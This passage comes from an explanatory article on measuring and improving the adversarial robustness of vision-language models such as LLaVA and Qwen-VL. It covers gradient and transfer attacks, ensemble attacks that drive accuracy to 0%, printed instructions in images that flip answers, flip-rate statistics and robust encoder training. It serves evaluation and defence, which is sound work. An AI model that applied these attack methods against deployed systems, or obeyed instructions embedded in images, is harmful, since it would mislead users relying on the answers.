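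A benchmark should use a separate perturbation for each question, because this gives the attacker the most freedom and so comes closest to the worst case. The attack across questions is a more realistic threat, but its score doesn't measure worst-case accuracy. It uses the same perturbation for 50 questions, and a change that spoils one answer may not affect another.

### What the attacker knows

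In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses one model, the surrogate, to create the perturbed image, then gives that image to another model. Transfer is the more realistic threat to a company's private model, but a vulnerable model can look safe when tested this way.

*Robust-LLaVA* has a clear example. Images that Malik and colleagues made against LLaVA with standard CLIP left LLaVA with the robust encoder FARE at 66.50% on VQA v2, practically its clean accuracy of 66.56%. When they attacked the FARE model directly with the same budget, 4/255, it scored 28.94%. (The transferred images may not have been the strongest available. They left the standard model itself at 33.42%, far above the 0.52% that the same paper reports for its full attack.)

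Transfer seems to depend mainly on whether the two models have similar vision components. When Zhang and colleagues attacked one version of InstructBLIP directly, its accuracy fell to 44.85%. Images made on a version of BLIP-2, which also has a Q-Former, were almost as effective, lowering it to 44.93%. LLaVA-1.5 has a different encoder and no Q-Former, and images made on InstructBLIP only reduced its accuracy from 78.32% to between 64% and 69%.

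A third kind of attack uses no gradients. In *When Surfaces Lie*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) warp and shade a picture as though it were on wrinkled fabric. They search for the most damaging wrinkles with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines the best candidates so far. They ran the search against a CLIP classifier, then gave the resulting images to VQA models. LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 68% to 45%, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Warping moves parts of the picture and can change a pixel's value by any amount, so this attack has no pixel budget and its result can't be ranked against one from an attack limited to 4/255.

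"Black-box" usually describes an attacker without access to the weights, as in that experiment, but the term is used inconsistently. Malik and colleagues tested random noise as a defence and called the setting black-box, although the attacker had the weights and gradients and lacked only the particular noise that the user would add. A report should therefore describe what the attacker knows instead of relying on the label. Malik and colleagues also tried an attacker who expects noise and averages the loss over several noisy copies of the image. The noise still helped the standard model, but they warn that this result does not extend to an attacker who can adapt fully to the defence.

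### Reference answers and numerical precision

In both papers by Malik and colleagues, the plain APGD attack runs for 100 steps at half precision, with one reference answer as the label. VQA scoring accepts several answers, so an attack that only lowers the probability of one may push the model to another accepted answer, such as from "yellow" to "yellow and brown", or from "yes" to "no" on a disputed question.

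An attack can fail even when it raises the loss, because the loss applies to an exact sequence of tokens, whereas the scoring procedure ignores capital letters and articles. If the perturbation makes "yellow" improbable and the model writes "Yellow" instead, its score stays the same.

Half precision can also weaken the attack. It saves memory and time by storing each number in 16 bits instead of single precision's 32, but the smallest positive number it can hold is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and anything much smaller becomes zero. The signed step does not change a pixel value whose gradient is zero, and a rounding error can reverse the sign of a small gradient. Gradients tend to be smallest when the model is almost certain of its answer, so the attack may stall on the most confident answers. The model is probably confident in some of these because of a language prior.

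### APGD-Ensemble

APGD-Ensemble deals with both problems in stages. Malik and colleagues follow a procedure from earlier work by Schlarmann and Hein:

1. Run APGD at half precision for 100 steps, using several reference answers as labels.
2. Set aside every question on which the score has already fallen below a threshold.
3. Attack the remaining questions again at single precision.

The staging saves compute, because the slow single-precision attack runs only on the questions that are hard to break. It also gives the attacker several attempts at each question. If the evaluator keeps the lowest score from all the attempts, the accuracy is

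$$A_{\text{ens}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{k}\; s_{i,k}$$

where s_{i,k} is the score on question i after attempt k and N is the number of questions. This can be far below the accuracy under any one attempt. If two attacks each leave 30% of the answers correct but different questions survive each time, the combined accuracy is 0%. Taking the minimum is fair here, because an attacker needs only one perturbation that works.

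### The collapse of the standard encoder

The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 with standard CLIP on VQA v2. Each paper used 500 randomly sampled images per dataset.

| Attack and source | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, Malik and colleagues, 2026 | 75.46% | Not given | 28.40% | 26.34% |
| APGD, Malik and colleagues, *Robust-LLaVA* | 75.66% | 34.72% | 34.80% | 33.82% |
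| APGD-Ensemble, Malik and colleagues, 2026 | 75.46% | Not given | Not given | 0% |
| APGD-Ensemble, Malik and colleagues, *Robust-LLaVA* | 75.66% | 4.28% | 0.52% | 0% |

Under plain APGD, the model seems to keep between a third and almost half of its clean accuracy. Under APGD-Ensemble, it keeps almost none, even with a quarter of the budget. So an attacker could have changed nearly all the answers that stayed correct under plain APGD. Any protection that language priors gave those answers failed against a better search.

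The stronger attack changes the labels, the precision and the number of attempts together, so these results do not show which change mattered most. An evaluator could find out by making the changes one at a time. This would be worthwhile because trying several labels at half precision would take much less compute than running a second round at single precision.

A weak attack can also make a useless defence look good. According to both papers, Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested ordinary LLaVA with plain APGD in 2024 and reported that changing the text prompt made it more robust. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues tested prompt changes on image captioning with the stronger APGD-Ensemble. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures similarity to captions written by people. The standard model's score fell from 126.49 on clean images to 2.98 under attack at 4/255. The best of four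 prompt changes, adding a random sentence at the start, raised the attacked score only to 5.32.

### Why a flat curve is a warning

The plain APGD results in *Robust-LLaVA* hardly change between 2/255 and 8/255, even though the allowed perturbation quadruples. The 2026 results for TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, are similar. The standard model scored 6.20% at 4/255 and 6.52% at 8/255, but 0% under APGD-Ensemble. The small rise is fewer than two questions out of 500, so it is best read as no change.

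Every perturbation allowed at a budget of 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a perfect search at the larger budget would reach a loss at least as high, and normally higher. Accuracy does not have to fall whenever the loss rises, because the attacker maximizes the loss on a label rather than the number of wrong answers. But if accuracy stays the same as the budget grows, either the attack is failing to use the larger budget or accuracy has reached a floor below which this type of attack cannot push it.

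A plausible floor for accuracy on VQA v2 is about 25%, the overall score of a model that answers "yes" to every question. Yes/no questions make up roughly two-fifths of the dataset, and always answering "yes" scores about 61% on them. The 26–35% in the table is not far above this floor. Perhaps plain APGD had already destroyed most of the useful visual information, and the model was giving default answers.

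Zhang and colleagues' results make this more believable. When they attacked InstructBLIP using all 50 questions, accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 66.98% to 17.56%, but on yes/no questions it fell only from 94.29% to 71.13%. In that test, one perturbation had to work for all 50 questions. But on VizWiz, where each image has one question and the attacker knew it, yes/no accuracy was still 63.71%, down from 81.74%.

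But default answers would set a floor on accuracy only for an attack that removes visual information. Random noise, a feature attack or a transferred image can leave the model with little to go on except the question, so its accuracy should level off near its blind accuracy. A whole-model attack also works against the default answer, so accuracy can fall well below that level. Accuracy fell to 0% under APGD-Ensemble, so the 26–35% was not a floor for this kind of attack. The two explanations are compatible, since the correct answers that remained may have been default answers that a better attack could still change.

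In *Robust-LLaVA*, the standard model's CIDEr score for captioning under plain APGD fell from 20.59 to 12.35 to 8.36 as the budget rose from 2/255 to 8/255. The larger budget made the attack more effective on captioning, which is further evidence that the flat VQA curve probably has to do with VQA's short answers, single labels and lenient scoring.

Several checks help to separate a weak attack from a floor:

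- Plot the loss as well as the accuracy. If the loss rises with the budget while accuracy stays flat, the label is probably at fault. If the loss is flat too, the search has stalled, and the evaluator should try single precision and more steps.
- Start the search at 8/255 from the perturbation found at 4/255. The best loss then can't be lower than before.
- Attack once with an unlimited budget. The attacker can now replace the photograph with any picture at all, so accuracy should fall close to zero. If 30% of the answers survive, the attack is not working properly.
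- Attack the surviving questions again with other reference answers, new random starting points and wrong answers as targets.
- Compare the surviving answers with the blind answers, separately for each question type. A floor due to priors is plausible only if most of them match and the earlier checks have found no fault.

A falling curve does not prove that an attack is strong either. In *Robust-LLaVA*, plain APGD gave LLaVA with FARE a gentle decline from 44.70% at 2/255 to 39.66% at 8/255. That looks reasonable, but APGD-Ensemble reduced the 8/255 figure to 21.96%.

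### What a report must state

In the table of results for standard CLIP, the two papers report 28.40% and 34.80% for what seems to be the same APGD attack on the same type of model at 4/255. With 500 questions in each sample, the difference is a little more than chance would usually produce. The two models may come from different training runs, or some setting may differ. Readers can judge such a gap only if the report gives the details of the attack.

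The report should state the image resolution, because it determines how many values the attacker can change. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 values, fewer than half as many as a 336 by 336 image. The original versions of FARE and Sim-CLIP, another robust encoder, worked at 224, so Malik and colleagues retrained both at 336 to match standard CLIP. The report should also state whether the attacker changes the original photograph or the resized copy that enters the encoder, and whether the attack still works after the pixel values are rounded to whole numbers and saved.

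Strong attacks take a lot of compute, which keeps samples small. Running 100 steps on 500 questions takes 50,000 forward and backward passes for a single label, and running 10,000 steps on 25 images with three targets each takes 750,000. If an attack fails on all 25 images, the true success rate could still be as high as about 11% at the 95% confidence level.

| What to state | Details | Example: VQA tests by Malik and colleagues, 2026 |
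|---|---|---|
| Budget | The norm and every ε, with results for each | ℓ∞, 4/255 and 8/255 |
| Steps | Number of steps and restarts, and the step size if fixed | 100 steps of APGD |
| Precision | For the attack and for the final answer | APGD at half precision; the ensemble at half, then single |
| Labels | How many reference answers, and any targets | One for APGD, several for the ensemble |
| Resolution | Image size, and whether the attack comes before or after resizing | 336 × 336 for CLIP, FARE and Sim-CLIP |
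| Sample size | Number of images and questions, and how the evaluator chose them | 500 random images per dataset |
| Attacker's knowledge | Weights, gradients, question, reference answers and any defence | White-box, with the question and reference answers |

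## Scoring accuracy and answer stability under ordinary image changes

A small image change can alter a model's answer even when it isn't designed to fool the model. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. The model answered "yes", but it answered "no" when they shifted the picture two pixels to the left, and the answer kept changing under other small shifts. The model's probabilities swung widely instead of hovering around 50%, so the changes were not the result of a near tie.

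If an attacked image had produced the same "no", an evaluator would probably have attributed it to the attack. Evaluations therefore need ordinary image changes as a control, to measure how often answers change without an attack.

### Choosing the control

The simplest control is to run the unchanged image twice, which reveals whether a model's answers are as erratic as Kimi K3's in the driving experiment above. The control closest to an attack is random noise with the same maximum size, which isn't optimized to change the answer. If noise at 4/255 flips 5% of the answers and an attack at 4/255 flips 50%, most of the attack's effect comes from the attacker's search for a perturbation that changes the answer.

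Photographs in normal use are often shifted or rotated slightly, compressed as JPEGs, or mildly blurred. Like the fabric warping described earlier, these changes don't stay within a small limit on how much each pixel may change. Moving the banana by two pixels can change a pixel's value by more than 100 steps. Training an encoder to resist small pixel changes therefore doesn't guarantee stable answers when the image shifts.

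A harmless change must also leave the correct answer unchanged. Inverting the colours of a photograph turns a yellow banana blue, so a model that answers "blue" is marked wrong even though it describes the altered image correctly. Heavy blur causes a similar problem because it can remove the detail needed to answer the question. For the same reason, it can serve as a test, though a poor one, of how a model answers without seeing the image.

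It is hard to judge by eye which changes are mild. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 types of change to images, most at three strengths. On MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test of perception and reasoning, severe darkening lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which scrambles pixels locally, lowered it by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and warping. Saxena and colleagues suspect that such changes disturb the patches that the encoder is built to process, but they did not test this directly. Evaluators should use several kinds of change, since a model may happen to handle one kind well.

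### Four measures

Let A be clean accuracy and A′ the accuracy on the changed images, called adversarial accuracy when the changes come from an attack. The relative drop is

$$D = 1 - \frac{A'}{A}$$

When Malik and colleagues' attack took LLaVA from 75.46% to 28.40%, the relative drop was 62%. This measure makes it easier to compare models that start from different clean accuracies, but it ignores how much of that accuracy needed the image in the first place. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide the loss by the gap between clean and blind accuracy:

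$$\frac{A - A'}{A - A_{\text{blind}}}$$

Mild glass blur removes a larger share of the image's contribution on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench, even though it lowers the score by fewer points (5.5 compared with 8.1). Images add an average of 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro and 46.7 on MMBench, so the blur removes about 46% of that gain on MMMU-Pro and 17% on MMBench. A loss of 100% would mean the model does no better than it would without an image.

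The ratio becomes erratic when the image adds little. On a sample of 532 MMMU-Pro questions, Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 7.1 points from the images, and its average over all the changes was −6.8%, which would imply that damaging the images helped.

The other two measures compare answers instead of scores. Suppose the evaluator makes K changed versions of each of N images. If aᵢ is the answer for the original image i and aᵢₖ is the answer for its version k, the flip rate per perturbation is

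$$F = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_{ik} \neq a_i]$$

and the share of images flipped at least once is

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_{ik} \neq a_i \text{ for at least one } k]$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. V can only stay the same or rise as the evaluator adds versions, so it is hard to interpret without K. Neither measure needs a reference answer, but both need capitals and punctuation to be standardized as in ordinary scoring. Some papers, including *VLM-RobustBench*, count only changes from a right answer to a wrong one, which gives a lower rate.

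### Why accuracy can stay level

Accuracy barely changes if about as many answers go from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports 27,944 tests of Qwen3-VL-2B on slightly shifted images from SEEDBench, a multiple-choice benchmark. In 694 tests a right answer became wrong, and in 618 a wrong answer became right. Accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points, although 4.7% of the answers had changed between right and wrong. The full flip rate, which also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, was about 6%.

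Errors can also change systematically while overall accuracy barely moves. In one test, Rosenfeld and colleagues printed the words *Answer "Yes"* on the images. Accuracy rose from 73% to 81% on questions whose correct answer was "yes" and fell from 81% to 71% on those whose correct answer was "no". With equal numbers of the two, overall accuracy would fall only from 77% to 76%.

*Can't Find Waldo* (2026), a study of image resolution and detail, examined whether wrong answers persist when the image changes. Only 11.4% of its samples stayed wrong under every version of the image. Another 38.7% were answered correctly under at least one other version, apparently after a wrong answer on the original. Some of these corrections must be luck, since each version gives the model another attempt.

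A low flip rate doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a model that answers "yellow" to every question never flips. Among the eight models that Wani and colleagues tested on SEEDBench, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B had the fewest flipped images but was also the least accurate, at 33.0%. A report of the flip rate should therefore always include the clean accuracy, and preferably the blind accuracy too.

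### How often ordinary changes flip an answer

Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 versions of each image. Eight shift it sideways by up to 16 pixels, moving the strip cut off at one edge to the opposite edge, and eight add or remove a border of up to 16 pixels. Three shrink it slightly, two rotate it by 30°, one in each direction, and six add a short printed text. They ran five open models with random sampling turned off, so that a model should give the same answer to the same input.

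The main benchmark was NaturalBench, which has 7,600 samples and, like VQA v2, pairs each question with two images that need different answers. Depending on the model, between 4% and 9% of image changes flipped the answer, but a far larger share of images had their answer flipped by at least one change.

| Model | Flip rate | Images flipped at least once | Expected if flips were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
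| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 23% | 67% |
| InternVL | 6% | 32% | 81% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 7% | 36% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 36% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 52% | 92% |

The last column follows from simple arithmetic. If each change flips 5% of the answers, and the flips are independent, the share of images that flip at least once in ten changes is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

If flips were independent, 75% of images would flip at least once across 27 changes. The measured shares are much lower, mostly below 40%, because the same images flip repeatedly. An image that flips at all does so under about five of the 27 changes on average.

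The visually unstable samples seem to be questions the model was unsure about. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 79% on NaturalBench overall and 88% on the 71% of samples that Rosenfeld and colleagues counted as visually stable. This implies a score of about 56% on the rest, little better than chance on questions with two possible answers. An attack would probably flip many of these answers, so it is more informative to report separately how many answers the attack changed among those that stayed the same under every ordinary image change.

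Rotation flipped answers more often than any other change in four of the five models, all but Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Some of these flips are legitimate, because a 30° turn can change the right answer to a question such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?" Rosenfeld and colleagues had a language model separate the questions that depend on orientation from those that don't, then rotated the images through a full circle in 30° steps. Answers flipped more often on the orientation-dependent questions, as they should, but they also flipped on a considerable number of the others.

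They also tested two closed models that are now old, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 560 images. Shifting the image sideways changed the answer at least once for 19% of images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini, about the same as for the open models. Adding printed text changed the answer for 92% of images with GPT-4o and 41% with Gemini. The text was often an instruction, such as *You must answer "I don't know"*, so this is closer to an attack than to a harmless change. It also accounts for most of GPT-4o's overall figure of 93%, which would be misleading as a measure of instability under ordinary image changes.

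Flip rates are higher on other datasets. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B under changes such as altered exposure, compression and blur. The rates ranged from 15% to 33% for robot scenes, from 39% to 63% for medical images and from 43% to 66% for questions that need several steps of reasoning. These test pools were assembled to evaluate a repair method, so the rates may not hold for the full datasets.

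Wani and colleagues also ran a PGD attack on SEEDBench with a budget of 8/255, and it succeeded more than 79% of the time. The flip rate was 6% for small shifts and 12% for rotation, so ordinary instability can explain only a small part of the attack's success.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

With a sample of 500 questions, chance alone can move the result by several points. For an accuracy A measured on N independent questions, the approximate 95% interval is

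$$A \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}}$$

At 30% accuracy on 500 questions, this formula gives a margin of ±4.0 points, so the true value could plausibly be from 26% to 34%. The formula assumes that every answer scores 0 or 1, but VQA also gives partial credit, which makes the interval slightly narrower.

Suppose one model scores 30% under attack and another scores 34%. If each answered a different set of 500 questions, the difference is 4 ± 5.8 points, so the true difference could easily be zero.

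If they answered the same 500 questions, the evaluator can do better by comparing them question by question. Both models tend to get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, and those questions say nothing about which model is better. Only the disagreements matter. Let b be the number of questions that only the second model gets right, and c the number that only the first gets right. The standard error of the difference is

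$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

With b = 35 and c = 15, the difference is still 4 points, but the 95% interval narrows to ±2.7, or 1.3 to 6.7, so the second model is probably better. How much pairing narrows the interval depends on how much the models agree. If their successes were unrelated, we might expect b = 120 and c = 100, and the interval would be ±5.8 again, no narrower than without pairing.

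The same method can compare one model's scores on original and changed images. When answers can earn partial credit, the evaluator takes the difference between the two scores on each question and computes the standard error of those differences. These calculations require the score for every question, so readers can't make this more precise comparison if a paper publishes only averages.

### Corrupted images in scientific questions

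In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested models on multiple-choice science questions, where a blurred subscript can change the answer. They ran seven models on two chemistry sets, ScienceQA-Chemistry and the harder MMJEE-Chemistry, and five of the seven on the mathematics set MathVista. They blurred, rotated and cropped the images and lowered their contrast, applying each change at four strengths.

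Their Robustness Corruption Index (RCI) is the plain average of four terms: the relative drop in accuracy, the change in calibration error (how far the model's confidence departs from its accuracy), the loss of variety in its answers, and a weighted rate of right answers becoming wrong. Higher values mean more damage. If a model gives no confidence values, the index averages the other three terms. The results for five of the models on ScienceQA-Chemistry were:

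| Model | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy when corrupted | Relative drop | Average RCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.11% | 84.04% | 1.3% | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.23% | 84.18% | 3.5% | 0.073 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.11% | 80.25% | 5.7% | 0.100 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 39.36% | 39.36% | 0% | 0.182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.51% | 43.55% | 25.6% | 0.348 |

The index is hard to interpret. LLaVA-NeXT lost no accuracy, yet its RCI is almost three times that of InternVL. Its accuracy was also exactly the same on clean and corrupted MathVista images, so it may have been giving the same letter whatever the image. The flip rate, unlike the index, would show whether it was.

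In a second test, Rehman and Shafique removed growing portions of the image from one side at a time. InternVL's average accuracy on ScienceQA-Chemistry fell to 42.75%, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B averaged 71.28%, though the two models had been nearly equal under blur and rotation. This test removes evidence, and sometimes the labels of the answer options, so it doesn't measure stability under harmless changes.

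The chemistry samples also appear to be very small. The published percentages are consistent with about 94 questions in ScienceQA-Chemistry and 46 in MMJEE-Chemistry. (Gemini 3.5 Flash's 58.00% on ScienceQA-Chemistry isn't possible with 94 questions, so it may come from another sample.) With 94 questions, an accuracy of 85% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±7 points, which is too wide to rank the top three models by their averages. With 46 questions, GPT-4.1's 21.74% on clean MMJEE-Chemistry images is ten correct answers, with an interval of roughly ±12 points. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's apparent improvement on that set, from 13.04% to 17.80% when the images were corrupted, is about two more correct answers.

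Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on the clean MMJEE-Chemistry images, so its relative drop is undefined. Rehman and Shafique repeated the run and don't think the result is an implementation error. But the same model averaged 13.59% when parts of the images were missing, so a problem with the prompt or with reading the answers is hard to rule out.

### Changing the image and the question together

Real users may send a blurred photograph with a misspelt question. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) examined whether a model that handles each problem separately also handles both together. It applied five types of image change (blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast) and five types of surface change to the question, such as typing errors and irregular capitals, to 1,500 questions from three VQA datasets. Each type of change had four strengths, so every question had 20 image-only tests, 20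 question-only tests and 400 joint tests. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Joint accuracy | Questions passed clean and in all 40 single tests | Share of these that failed at least one joint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.33% | 38.58% | 145 | 61.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.13% | 66.63% | 550 | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.47% | 67.28% | 540 | 28.7% |
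| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.60% | 72.96% | 658 | 25.8% |

Average accuracy fell by only 2.5 to 4.2 points, but more than a fifth of the questions answered correctly under every individual change were answered incorrectly under at least one combination of changes. Qwen2.5-VL kept its correct answer to one question, "black", when either the image was mildly blurred or the text was slightly garbled, but changed it to "brown" when both were.

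Individual failures were rare, with Qwen2.5-VL failing 0.51% of the joint tests on those 540 questions. If these failures were independent, about 87% of the questions would fail at least once in 400 tests each, but only 28.7% did. As on NaturalBench, the failures concentrate on particular questions.

Testing only the strongest changes would have missed many failures. Among the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL failed at least one weaker combination.

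With so many tests per question, a few accidental errors could produce a large share of the failed questions. Wan and Wang therefore reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models, along with an equal number of joint tests that had passed. About 90% of the failures recurred, while only 0.3% and 0.6% of the passes became failures. They also checked by hand 71 failures from questions that had failed only once, and upheld 57. Random variation and judging errors therefore explain some of the failures, but not most.

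Wan and Wang could pair the four models' results because all the models received identical inputs. They estimated the intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the original images and recalculates the result. An image's questions and tests all stay together in the resampling, so 400 versions of one question don't count as 400 independent observations.

The pairing reversed one ranking. Qwen2.5-VL had a higher joint accuracy than LLaVA, 67.28% against 66.63%. But on the 141,396 joint tests whose clean and single versions all four models had passed, the share of answers that stayed correct was 0.40 percentage points lower for Qwen2.5-VL than for LLaVA (95% interval 0.22 to 0.61).

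## How robust vision encoders are trained

The many published methods for training robust encoders differ mainly in the target, meaning what the encoder's output for an attacked image should resemble. The target determines how much of CLIP's original knowledge the encoder retains.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the training program searches for the perturbations that raise the loss most, then updates the encoder's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. As a formula, this is a min-max problem:

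$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the network f, x for an image and y for its target. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimization is ordinary training.

Adversarial training has to compute new perturbations for every batch because the weights change after every update. With ten PGD steps, each update takes ten extra forward and backward passes through the network. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) estimates that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the compute. To save time, the recipes below use between two and ten steps, so the encoders train against weaker attacks than they face in evaluations, which typically use 100 steps.

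### TeCoA and class labels

CLIP has a text encoder, ψ, as well as its image encoder, φ, and both produce vectors in the same space. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its vector with those of texts such as "A photo of a banana" and picks the text with the highest cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains the image encoder to do this correctly on attacked images:

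$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

Here z is the attacked image, t_k is the text for class k, and y is the correct class. The classes are the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of these defences, ordinary adversarial training breaks the link between images and text that CLIP depends on, and TeCoA was the first method designed to preserve that link.

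The name now refers to two versions. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that the original used two PGD steps with a budget of 1/255 for ten epochs (passes through the data). Later comparisons often use ten steps and two epochs, which gives better results.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identify two weaknesses in TeCoA training. One is that it uses a fixed set of texts, so it can distort concepts that are not among the ImageNet classes. "Banana" is a class, for example, but its label doesn't mention colour. If an attack makes a yellow banana look green to the encoder, the loss may not rise as long as the image still matches "A photo of a banana". An encoder can therefore do well in TeCoA training and still lose information that a VQA model needs.

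The other weakness is that cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so training can stretch or shrink each image's vector without affecting the loss. LLaVA's projector, however, uses the vectors without normalizing their length. Retraining the projector could correct for this, but Schlarmann and colleagues see no easy solution to the problem of the fixed texts.

### FARE and the original CLIP vector

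Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor the text encoder. Its target is the vector that the original CLIP, φ_org, gives for the clean image x:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\right\|_2^2$$

The maximum includes the clean image, since a perturbation can be zero. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would therefore map the clean image and every attacked version within the budget to CLIP's original vector for the clean image.

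Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that a small change in the image vector can only slightly change its similarity to any text t. With φ_FT as the fine-tuned encoder,

$$\left|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))\right| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2},\, \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)\|_2}\right)\left\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\right\|_2$$

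Suppose the original vector for the banana photograph has length 10 and the new one lies 0.5 away from it. Then the photograph's similarity to any text changes by at most 0.1, whether the text is an ImageNet label or a phrase like "a yellow banana" or "a green banana". The similarities to those two phrases could move in opposite directions, so "yellow" is guaranteed to stay ahead only if it led by more than 0.2.

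FARE training runs for two epochs on ImageNet, which Schlarmann and colleagues estimate takes about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. They trained one version with a budget of 2/255 and another with 4/255, which later papers call FARE² and FARE⁴. The larger budget gives more protection but moves the encoder further from CLIP. With nothing else in LLaVA changed, clean accuracy on VQA v2 was 74.5% with CLIP, 71.7% with FARE² and 68.3% with FARE⁴.

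### Sim-CLIP and cosine similarity

Hossain and Imteaj (2024) argue in *Sim-CLIP* that FARE's squared distance makes similar images hard to tell from different ones, because distances between vectors with many dimensions become nearly equal. Sim-CLIP instead maximizes the cosine similarity between the clean image's vector, R_c, and the attacked image's vector, R_p.

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so the two measures rank pairs identically by closeness. Cosine similarity differs only in ignoring length, which Schlarmann and colleagues blame for some of TeCoA's problems in LLaVA.

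A more important difference is that Sim-CLIP has no frozen copy of CLIP. It is a Siamese method, meaning that both images pass through the same encoder with the same changing weights. Such training can collapse, because an encoder that outputs one vector for every image achieves perfect similarity. Hossain and Imteaj try to prevent this with a "stop-gradient", sg, which treats one of the vectors as a constant:

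$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sim-CLIP}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\cos(R_p,\, \text{sg}(R_c)) + \cos(R_c,\, \text{sg}(R_p))\Big)$$

As written, the Sim-CLIP formula can't prevent a collapse. Each term supplies half of the gradient that the other leaves out, so together they give exactly half the gradient of the plain cosine loss. SimSiam, an earlier Siamese method, avoids this by adding a small prediction network to one side, but Sim-CLIP's formula has none. Sim-CLIP more likely succeeds because training starts from CLIP and lasts only two epochs at a low learning rate. That would also explain why the encoder stays close to CLIP even though the loss doesn't refer to CLIP's original vectors.

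The paper is also unclear about the attack used in training. It describes an attack on the image's true label, but says that training discards the labels.

### AdPO and preferred descriptions

AdPO trains the encoder through a whole vision-language model. Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *ADPO*, adapt direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on pairs of responses by making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Here the model writes both responses. The preferred one, y_w, is its description of the clean image, and the rejected one, y_l, is its description of the attacked image:

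$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PIO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, p)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x_{\text{adv}}, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x_{\text{adv}}, p)}\right)$$

In this formula, π is the probability under the current model, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, p is the prompt, and x_adv is the attacked image. σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds.

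Suppose the model describes the clean photograph as a banana in a bowl and the attacked one as a skateboard. The loss makes "banana" more likely for the clean image and "skateboard" less likely for the attacked image. It doesn't directly make "banana" more likely for the attacked image, so Liu and colleagues add a second loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AIO}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}\big(\pi(y_w^t \mid y_w^{<t}, x_{\text{adv}}, p)\big)\, \log \pi(y_w^t \mid y_w^{<t}, x_{\text{adv}}, p)$$

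The factor in front of the logarithm weights each token of the preferred description by the model's current confidence in it. Liu and colleagues use it to limit overfitting. A possible drawback is that the words the attack damages most receive the least correction, because a token whose probability has dropped to 1% under attack gets one-ninetieth the weight of a token at 90%.

Running a 7-billion-parameter model inside the training loop would take a lot of compute, so AdPO uses a small model, with a language model of 450 million parameters, and updates only the vision encoder. Liu and colleagues then move that encoder into LLaVA-1.5. The transfer can work only if the encoder's new vectors still work with LLaVA-1.5's projector, which was not used in the training, so in practice AdPO also has to keep those vectors close to CLIP's.

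### DAFT and captions

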